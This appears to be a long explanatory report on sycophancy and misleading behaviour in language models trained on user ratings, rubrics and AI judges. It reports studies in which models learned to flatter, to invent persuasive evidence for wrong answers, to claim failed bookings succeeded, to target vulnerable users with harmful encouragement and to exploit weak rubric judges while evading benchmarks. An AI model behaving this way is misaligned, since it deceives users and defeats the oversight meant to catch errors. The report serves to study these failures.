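Two studies of openly documented models find that much of the flattery that preference training amplifies is present before that training begins. Developers usually start with pretraining, in which a model learns to continue ordinary text. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns to imitate good answers to requests. Training on people's preferences comes after that.

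Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage. Each cell gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after pretraining, fine-tuning, preference training and the final stage:

| | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when challenged | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7 |
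| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5 |
| Validates or avoids challenging the user | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning added much more, between 27 and 35 points, on the last test, which uses requests for personal advice and similar prompts. The biggest late increase was in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, which rose by almost 12 points in a final stage of training on verifiable tasks. So a reward unrelated to pleasing people doesn't guarantee a less sycophantic model.

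Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data is more to blame for sycophancy than human preferences are. This may understate the effect of preferences, because they can also shape the answers used in fine-tuning. OpenAI, for example, fine-tunes on answers written by people or by existing models. If a model trained on human preferences wrote the answers, a new model could learn sycophancy by imitating them, and this would be measured as an effect of fine-tuning.

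The answer also depends on which behaviour one measures. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They separated a model's confidence in its answer from the influence of the user's suggestion:

gap = log p(model's answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

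The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model gives the right answer, A, a probability of 60% and a wrong answer, B, 20%, so the gap is 1.10. The user says "I think the answer is B", and the probabilities change to 40% for A and 45% for B. The push is 1.22, so the model switches. A more confident model that started at 90% and 5% has a gap of 2.89, so the same push would not change its answer. It would look less sycophantic even though the user had influenced it just as much.

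By this measure, every pretrained model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's than to an unreliable person's. But these models mostly kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with later training changed its answer more often than its pretrained original did, even at the same level of confidence. When the user named an alternative, most of these later versions changed high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model weighing evidence would change its answer less often when it was more confident.

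In Yang and colleagues' test, by contrast, pretrained models gave in more than the later versions. The difference may come from the challenges, which escalated from a simple objection to appeals to authority, then reasons and finally cited sources. Those additions could sway a pretrained model that gives weight to claims in its prompt, even if a simple objection would not.

Neither study isolates training on users' own ratings, so they don't rule out the click reward as a cause of sycophancy in GPT-4o. They do show that much sycophancy would remain without such a reward. The models are also small, with three to eight billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to leading commercial assistants.

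### Warmth without agreement

A high sycophancy score can partly reflect ordinary kindness. The advice test that Yang and colleagues used counts emotional validation as a sign of sycophancy, so an answer that begins "That sounds really painful" may raise the score even if it goes on to disagree. For someone who has just lost a job, that sentence may be part of a good answer.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warmer tone had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends, but telling them they were right had a large effect. A chatbot can therefore be friendly and still tell people what they got wrong. Toning down the cheerfulness Meta's chatbot learned from heart reactions would also not, on its own, make its advice more honest.

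People also differ in how much warmth they want, as the contrast between WildChat's and Meta's users suggests. Adapting a system to each person would respect these differences, but it could make flattery worse for people who like it. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes increased sycophancy, although the company has no evidence that this happens broadly.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted remedy, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is:

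λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the example with the 59% preference, λ is 0.36, equal to the lead that the raters gave to agreement. The penalty doesn't change the rest of the reward, so the model can still learn to be clear or kind. It also doesn't remove any sycophancy that the model had before this stage of training. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this could be most of the model's sycophancy.

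Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their version of the penalty, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. Those experiments used the penalized reward to pick the best of several answers. Training a model with the penalty would be riskier, because the model could learn to agree in ways the measure misses, for instance by adopting the user's framing without endorsing it outright.

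The detector also has to identify when the user is wrong. This is feasible for a factual claim, such as that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. But when the woman asks whether she was right to refuse her brother the money, the system has only her side of the story, and agreeing with her may be flattery or good advice.

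## Can a model learn to mislead the people who rate it?

Users can at least see flattery, but they can't complain about a mistake they haven't noticed. Training on their ratings could therefore make a model's mistakes harder to spot. That would mislead users even if the model had nothing resembling an intention to deceive them.

Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 10% of answers in which they notice an error and to 0.5% of all other answers. Two models each answer wrongly 10% of the time. Users notice half of the first model's errors, so its thumbs-down rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.975%. They notice none of the second model's errors, so its rate is 0.5%. Training on ratings would favour the second model, although both are wrong equally often.

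With these numbers, the rate for any model is:

thumbs-down rate = 0.5% + 9.5% × e × d

Here e is the share of answers that are wrong and d is the share of errors that users notice. Halving either one improves the first model's rating to about 0.74%. Ratings can also favour the less accurate model. A model that is wrong 30% of the time without anyone noticing scores 0.5%, which is better than the 0.595% scored by a model that is wrong 2% of the time and has half its errors noticed.

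### Evaluators with a few minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference training has this effect on real people. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare people's approval with the model's accuracy. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

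They tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers. The Chatbot Arena votes resemble usage feedback. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

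Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training:

| | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
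| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the errors were. With the Chatbot Arena reward, the share of these errors that evaluators declined to approve fell from 53% to 30%, which means d fell. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than a coin toss after training.

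After training, the model's invented evidence was more convincing and its faulty programs were harder to read. One of these programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote for it, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

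As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem and that reinforcement learning doesn't produce it automatically.

### Could the model have found the right answer?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the experiment had serious flaws. They examined the code and found that the training software had cut off most of each passage. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model, which was never given the passage, couldn't recognise it. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained model answered with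 the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, which is no better than guessing. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model again learned little. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only reason for the original result.

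The correction covers only the questions with the Chatbot Arena reward, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming result may be more reliable, since most of the problem descriptions were intact. The software cut off about a third of them and also limited the length of the programs, which could have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either. But they don't mention this in their paper, where they present the set-up as standard practice. The critics' objection is convincing as a point about how often ordinary training would produce such behaviour, since a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a story would let it read the story.

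Even so, the flawed version resembles some of the questions that people ask chatbots. If the woman with the brother asks whether he is still angry, the model can't know and she can't immediately check. A confident guess may earn a better rating than "I can't tell". Unlike the reward model, the human evaluators had the passage, yet they approved more of the wrong answers after training. So arguments that scored well with a reward model that lacked the passage also persuaded people who had it but were short of time.

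These were small models from 2023. A stronger model is more likely to find the right answer, which reduces the need for a misleading one, but it can also argue better for a wrong one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems instructed to persuade changed people's political views more than champion debaters did, and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

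### Different treatment for susceptible users

A user's messages can reveal what she wants to hear, whereas a model usually has no such information about paid evaluators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of this difference in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment, and the critics accept that training on user feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

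The researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users simulated by another language model. These users talked through personal problems, tried to book tickets, decided whether to try something harmful, or discussed politics. The original model had gone through safety training and mostly behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the software failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to react badly to news of an error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

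At first, all the simulated users gave feedback that encouraged bad behaviour. This is plausible for a failed booking, because no user could see the failure. It is less plausible for conversations about personal problems, where many people would appreciate advice they didn't want to hear. Williams and colleagues therefore had only a small share of users give such feedback in those conversations. Even when the share was 2%, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour with these users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The model could recognise them from background information in the conversation, which described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when other details set them apart.

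An invented example shows why a developer might miss this. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to encouragement to do something harmful. Of these users, 90% like getting that encouragement and only 20% like sound advice, which 90% of other users like. A model that gives everyone sound advice satisfies 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 20% = 88.6% of users. A model that encourages the susceptible users and gives everyone else sound advice satisfies 90%. In an A/B test, this would look like a modest general improvement.

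Williams and colleagues tried two main safeguards. The first, mixing conventional safety examples into the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve scores on standard safety tests, so it could give a developer false confidence.

The second safeguard used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of it worked best in every case. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking at all, which the judge was less likely to recognise as a problem. Removing overtly harmful conversations also didn't always stop a model from learning overt harm, because the borderline conversations left in the training data pushed it in the same direction.

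Tests on Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, showed similar increases in harmful behaviour. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) later found that training models to win over simulated audiences increased deception along with sales, votes and engagement. These findings make the result less likely to be a quirk of one model, but both studies depend on simulated people.

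### What real users rate highly

Anthropic has better evidence about real people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows whether the harm occurred.

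Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Usually the chatbot confirmed what a user already believed, including elaborate ideas about being persecuted. It invented facts less often. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development.

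Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up clicks than average, for all three kinds of harm. A developer who trained on these clicks without correction would risk rewarding some of the conversations most likely to cause harm.

This doesn't show that training on clicks taught Claude to behave this way. People who seek reassurance may be more generous with their ratings, whatever the chatbot writes, and people who rate conversations are not typical of all users. The classification also has limits, although over 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. The study does confirm that some real users approve of answers that may harm them, as Williams and colleagues assumed in their simulation.

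In 0.018% of conversations, the transcripts showed signs that users had acted against their own values with the chatbot's help. Some had sent relatives, partners or former partners messages it had drafted, then regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. The woman with the brother might likewise click the thumbs-up on a firm, fluent refusal, send it, and realise after his reply that she would never have put it like that.

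In another 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Most of those who acted on such a belief still held it and expressed no regret, so they would have no reason to change a favourable rating.

### Would real users be harder to fool?

One objection to the simulations is that a language model playing a user is too easily pleased. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this by having 451 people do the same 165 customer-service tasks as 31 simulated users. The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to real people. Different groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. The simulated users were more cooperative than people, and when the chatbot made a mistake, they tended to try something else without objecting. They also rated it more generously. GPT-5.1's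 overall ratings, for example, were too high by 18% of the scale.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several other studies in which language models playing users were also predictable and unusually cooperative. Real users might therefore punish some of the behaviour that simulated users reward.

But Zhou and colleagues compared simulated customers with crowdworkers who were assigned to play ordinary customers and had no trip of their own at stake. They didn't study people in distress or people who depend on a chatbot, and they didn't train a model on ratings from either the crowdworkers or the simulations. Their results give good reason to distrust the exact speed and extent of the harm in Williams and colleagues' simulation. They give less reason to doubt the failed booking result, because a real customer couldn't see the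 error either. Williams and colleagues didn't try their method on the public, partly because of cost and ethical problems.

Another reply is that real users come back. Someone who turns up at the airport without a ticket will find out that the chatbot was wrong, and she may complain or switch to a competitor. Nobody has tested whether this would be enough to make training favour the more accurate model. Chai's experiments showed that developers can train for retention, but the experiments didn't measure quality separately.

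Suppose users of the two models from the beginning later discover half of the errors they missed, and go back and rate those answers as harshly as if they had noticed at once. The first model's thumbs-down rate rises to about 1.21% and the second's to 0.975%. The gap halves, but the second model still has the lower rate, and would keep it unless users discovered every error. In practice, few users would return to an old conversation to change a rating. Developers could instead ask for judgments after the outcome is known, though for many conversations it never becomes clear whether the advice was good.

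Companies can also look for harm in overall statistics instead of relying on individual users. This worked to some extent for the flattery in GPT-4o, which affected so many people that OpenAI noticed within days. Williams and colleagues tested whether standard benchmarks would expose the behaviour in their simulation, but scores for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change even when the model had learned to mislead every user. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. An AI judge that read conversations like those in training was better at detecting obvious harm, but it could miss subtler cases such as discouraging a booking.

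Reading a small random sample wouldn't help much either. If severe cases make up 0.076% of conversations, as in Anthropic's data, someone who reads 200 conversations has about an 86% chance of finding none. But a developer can search the whole log, and the same rate implies more than 1,000 severe cases in 1.5 million conversations. Finding them required a definition of harm that didn't depend on whether the user was pleased.

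## Can delayed judgments, rubrics or AI judges do better?

Developers can judge an answer without relying on how pleased the user was at first. They could ask her again once she knows how things turned out, have experts write down what a good answer contains, or have another model judge the answer. Any of these methods could replace instant ratings or serve as a check on them.

### Rating advice after the outcome

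When users rate advice immediately, they are mostly predicting how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, she expects to be happy with it and rates the conversation highly. Training on her rating rewards the chatbot for raising her expectations, even if the claim was false. If she rates the conversation after using the television, the false claim counts against the chatbot.

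Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this as a difference between two values. In simplified form:

foresight value = Σₛ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σₛ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, and U(s) is how well the user's decision works out in that state. b(s) is the probability she gives s after talking to the chatbot, and P(s) is its probability according to a source that the chatbot's answer can't influence. Suppose the television has a 10% chance of having 8K resolution, and U is 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot makes her 90% sure that it does, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

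Waiting for real outcomes is slow and exposes people to the consequences of bad advice, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. A language model played a customer who questioned a chatbot and then chose one of three products or none. The chatbot could see a table of each product's price and eight features, but the customer had to ask about them. The simulation then revealed whether the chosen product met the customer's requirement before the customer judged which of two services was better.

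The researchers scored the real benefit to the customer as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement. For a suitable product, they divided the lowest price of any suitable product by the price paid, so a customer who paid $800 when a $600 product would have been enough scored 0.75. Training Llama 2 7B on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the real benefit below zero, while training it on ratings given in hindsight raised both.

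They then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the chatbot again and decided whether to return the product:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
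| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so participants couldn't tell at the time which chatbot was misleading them. An A/B test would need about 6,300 ratings per version to detect a difference of 0.05 points, and the result would favour the worse chatbot.

This experiment does well on two of the tests for a capability gain. The measure of real benefit doesn't depend on the user's opinion, and a friendlier tone can't raise it directly. There is also some evidence of improvement outside the training data. After training only on shopping, the hindsight model's average score on a set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while the other model's fell to 0.43. These results are mostly evidence of greater honesty, since the chatbot in the shopping task already had the product table and only had to report it correctly.

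The biggest limitation is that the shopping task had checkable answers. A program could have found the chatbot's false claims by comparing them with the table, without a simulated customer. People tested the finished chatbots, but all the training feedback came from a language model.

The method would also lose its main protection in a task such as the message to the brother. In the shop, the outcome depends on which product the customer buys, so the simulator doesn't have to read what the chatbot said about it. The simulator may still make errors, but the chatbot's wording can't cause them. A simulated brother would have to read the draft, so training could find wording that gets a good response from the simulation but annoys the real brother.

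Real hindsight avoids this problem. A chatbot could ask the woman the next day how her brother took the message. Her answer would be much closer to what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward. But many users would ignore the question, and those with a dramatic story might be the most likely to answer.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Asking people to think before they judge is a quicker way to improve on instant reactions. Social media offers evidence from real users of how much difference this makes, because recommendation algorithms have long learned from clicks, replies and viewing time.

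*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the person was to engage with them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

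Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only slightly higher than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the algorithm's political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random political tweet chosen by the algorithm would beat a random recent one about 45% of the time. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site.

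The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents was 0.24 standard deviations higher.

Considered preferences were biased toward people's own political side. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's stated preferences and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People who have time to think may still prefer to hear that they are right, so asking for considered judgments is unlikely to eliminate sycophancy.

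The study is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because an algorithm that picks from existing tweets can't develop new ways to please people, whereas a language model in training can. Participants also gave their opinions right after reading, so the study shows the effect of reflection but not of hindsight.

### Training with a rubric

Experts can often say what a good answer should contain without waiting for the outcome. A rubric turns their view into a reward by breaking one broad judgment into several narrow ones. For each prompt, an expert or a model writes a list of criteria and gives each a weight. The policy writes several answers, and an AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets. The reward is the weighted share:

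r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The rubric below for the message to the brother is invented, but its weights are from a published paper. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to avoiding a common mistake.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Draft D |
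|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly refuses the loan | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sounds affectionate | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has fewer than 50 words | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids mentioning the last loan | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The average reward is 0.75, so the update makes drafts like B more likely and drafts like C and D less likely, and hardly changes the likelihood of drafts like A.

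Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics using reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge. In the best version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. Training on these scores led to results up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, than training on scores given without a rubric. Results were also 7% better on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

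A smaller experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench conversations held back for testing, helps to explain the gain:

| What the reward relied on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| An overall score, with a reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

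A reference answer or a rubric added about eight points on its own, and the two together added 12. So part of the apparent benefit of rubrics comes from knowing a good answer in advance. Human-written rubrics were no better than the best model-written ones. However, *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites a later comparison, RubricBench, that found a persistent gap between experts' rubrics and models' rubrics.

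The HealthBench results are weak evidence of a capability gain, because the benchmark uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini gave both the rewards and the final scores. The GPQA result is more convincing because the questions are multiple choice, so an answer can't score better by being longer or mentioning more topics. But a gain on science questions is little evidence that rubrics improve advice on family quarrels.

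Criteria for writing are harder to specify in advance. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a method that learns them from experts' work. One model writes rubrics that score experts' texts as far as possible above the writing model's current texts. The writing model then trains on those rubrics, and the process repeats until the rubrics can no longer distinguish its texts from the experts'. The paper reports large gains in writing sections of academic papers and Wikipedia articles and in continuing prize-winning fiction. It warns that the rubrics may still be biased towards the model they were trained against. The method also needs plenty of expert examples, which are much easier to find for Wikipedia articles than for private messages.

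### Meeting the criteria with a worse answer

A rubric only approximates quality, so a model can still exploit it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, examined how this happens. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and the open model GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in others. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' decisions.

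Each time they tested the policy, the researchers looked at the criteria it had just learned to satisfy, according to the training judge. They calculated the weighted share that all three checkers rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Under the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the new "successes" were false. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

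Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to recommend seeing a doctor if a fever lasts three days, and to explain why. A judge might give full credit to an answer that omits the reason, assume the reason is implied, or accept a vague remark about fevers. These three errors were almost equally common, and their proportions barely changed during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training, without asking another model to check the answers. They ask the policy to write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compute how probable it finds the same answers with and without the rubric:

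Δ = average of [log π(answer | question) − log π(answer | question, rubric)]

The logarithms are averages per token, so long answers don't count for more. If Δ is close to zero, the policy already writes much as it would if it were shown the rubric. With the weak judge, Δ stopped improving at roughly the same time as the checkers' scores, while the training reward kept rising to the end. Δ can therefore show that a model has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric is missing something.

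Criteria missing from the rubric were a serious problem even with the strong judge. In medicine, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same three model families without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

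The likely cause is that over 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning. Less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. This gave the model a strong incentive to keep adding material. After training, it met more of the criteria for inclusion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the others (49.6%, down from 51.6%). For the message to the brother, a rubric with points for affection, a reason and an offer of other help could lead the model to write a page-long letter, which is longer than a sister would send.

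In another HealthBench experiment, *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) found almost no correlation between an answer's length and its rubric score (at most 0.08 in either direction). But the experiment's methods produced answers of similar average length (1,157 to 1,700 characters), so it is a poor test of what happens when training makes answers much longer.

Mahmoud and colleagues' findings are also limited, because all the judges in the final comparison were AI models. Perhaps the judges without a rubric undervalued thoroughness, which matters in medicine. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, and the number of incorrect claims rose as the answers got longer. These results also cast some doubt on the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which came from a similar model and the same weak judge. A benchmark that uses rubrics may reward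 the behaviour that makes the answers worse.

### Judges without a rubric

The simplest replacement for a user's rating is an AI judge's judgment. A developer asks a language model to score each answer from 1 to 10, or to choose between two answers, and uses the result as the reward. The judge can score answers that no user has seen and compare a thousand drafts of the same message without fatigue.

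A judge can also write comments. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) uses requests from WildChat to compare training a policy on a language model's scores with training it on the same model's written advice. The advice led to better results on new WildChat requests and on other chat benchmarks, with particularly large gains on AlpacaEval and WildBench. This was true whether the adviser was GPT-4o or a copy of the policy itself.

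This weakens one argument for usage feedback. Written comments can teach a model more than scores do, but the comments don't have to come from users. Some caution is necessary because the paper averages the three best checkpoints from each run, which a developer without a reliable test couldn't identify.

AI judges also have known biases. They favour length and changes of style, and may prefer answers that resemble their own. Mahmoud and colleagues used checkers from three companies partly to avoid depending on one model's biases.

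Training makes such biases more harmful, because the policy gets thousands of chances to be rewarded for exploiting them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in judges and reliably reproduced reward hacking. Because the bias is known, researchers can identify when the policy starts to exploit it, which is difficult in ordinary training, where several biases operate at once.

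A judge may also make the same mistakes as the policy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this with the errors they had inserted into answers. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between two revisions by a small model, only one of which had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors that it could fix by itself, but 72.2% of the time for errors that it could fix only after reading a complaint.

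A stronger judge should reduce this problem for ordinary factual errors, but it won't help if the missing information is private, such as what the woman told her brother last year.

### Is usage feedback worth its price?

To pass the fourth test, usage feedback has to do better than these alternatives would with the same resources. No published experiment appears to have compared the results of training the same model separately on usage feedback, rubrics and an AI judge's scores, with equal resources for each.

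Peng and colleagues come closest, because they compared a reward model trained on users' replies with conventional ones. On a test of choosing correct answers, their larger model scored 65.6%, against 64.4% for the best conventional model, which was almost nine times as large. They also used the larger model to train a chatbot, which improved at mathematics, instruction following and creative writing. For a given amount of data, replies from ten times as many users produced a better reward model, an advantage a small team of annotators can't match. But the reward models had different starting points, and nobody held the cost of the data equal.

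The price of expert rubrics is a rough benchmark for usage feedback. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang et al., 2026) collected 7,034 medical questions, mostly from users of Chatbot Arena and WildChat, each with two answers. For every question, three physicians chose the better answer. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric, one physician suggested changes and another checked them. If the two disagreed, they repeated the process. The work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or $2.16 per question.

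That is very little money for an AI company, so saving money on experts is a poor reason to use ratings from users. The total of 632 hours is also suspiciously low. If it covered everything, the physicians spent less than a minute on each judgment or review. If it covered only the rubrics, they spent about two minutes on each review, although a draft could have up to 20 criteria.

In the same project, each physician agreed with the original users' choices 60–64% of the time. Two physicians agreed with each other only about 70% of the time on average, since all three chose the same answer on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest. Most of the disagreement between users and physicians may therefore come from the difficulty of the questions, and a smaller part from real differences in what they value or know.

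Lyu and colleagues discarded the users' choices and trained on the physicians' rubrics. A four-billion-parameter model's score on the hardest part of HealthBench rose from 5.2% to 22.9%, slightly above the 20.8% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant. As in the other health experiments, though, the benchmark closely resembles the training.

Because users and physicians judged the same pairs of answers, a developer could run a much better comparison by training one model on each group's choices and having independent doctors and patients compare the results. Users' choices cost nothing extra, so a fair test would also let the user-trained model learn from more of them, up to the value of the physicians' time.

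### Users find the faults, experts define a good answer

*ClinAlign* already combines the two sources in a simple way, with users supplying the questions and physicians deciding what counted as a good answer. This keeps the training close to what people ask without rewarding the model for telling patients what they want to hear.

Lyu and colleagues also reduced the expert time needed per question. Working with physicians, they condensed the rubrics into 119 principles for different situations. Under one principle, for example, if a question needs a physical examination, the model should admit that it can't give a definite diagnosis and suggest a safe next step. GPT-5.1 then used the principles to write rubrics for another 16,872 questions. With this method, a larger, 30-billion-parameter model reached 33.4% on the same hard questions.

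Users could contribute complaints as well as questions. Rubrics are weakest on mistakes to avoid, which are what users complain about. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing such criteria from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that a model writing a rubric can't easily foresee which mistakes the model being trained will make. A developer could find those mistakes in a log of user complaints.

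*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns reusable rubrics from comments that people leave in the margins of documents, such as a supervisor's notes on a research proposal. These rubrics predicted new comments better than the alternatives did and helped language models revise the documents, but the evaluation relied on AI judges. The same approach could work for chatbot users' complaints, though these are usually less careful than supervisors' notes.

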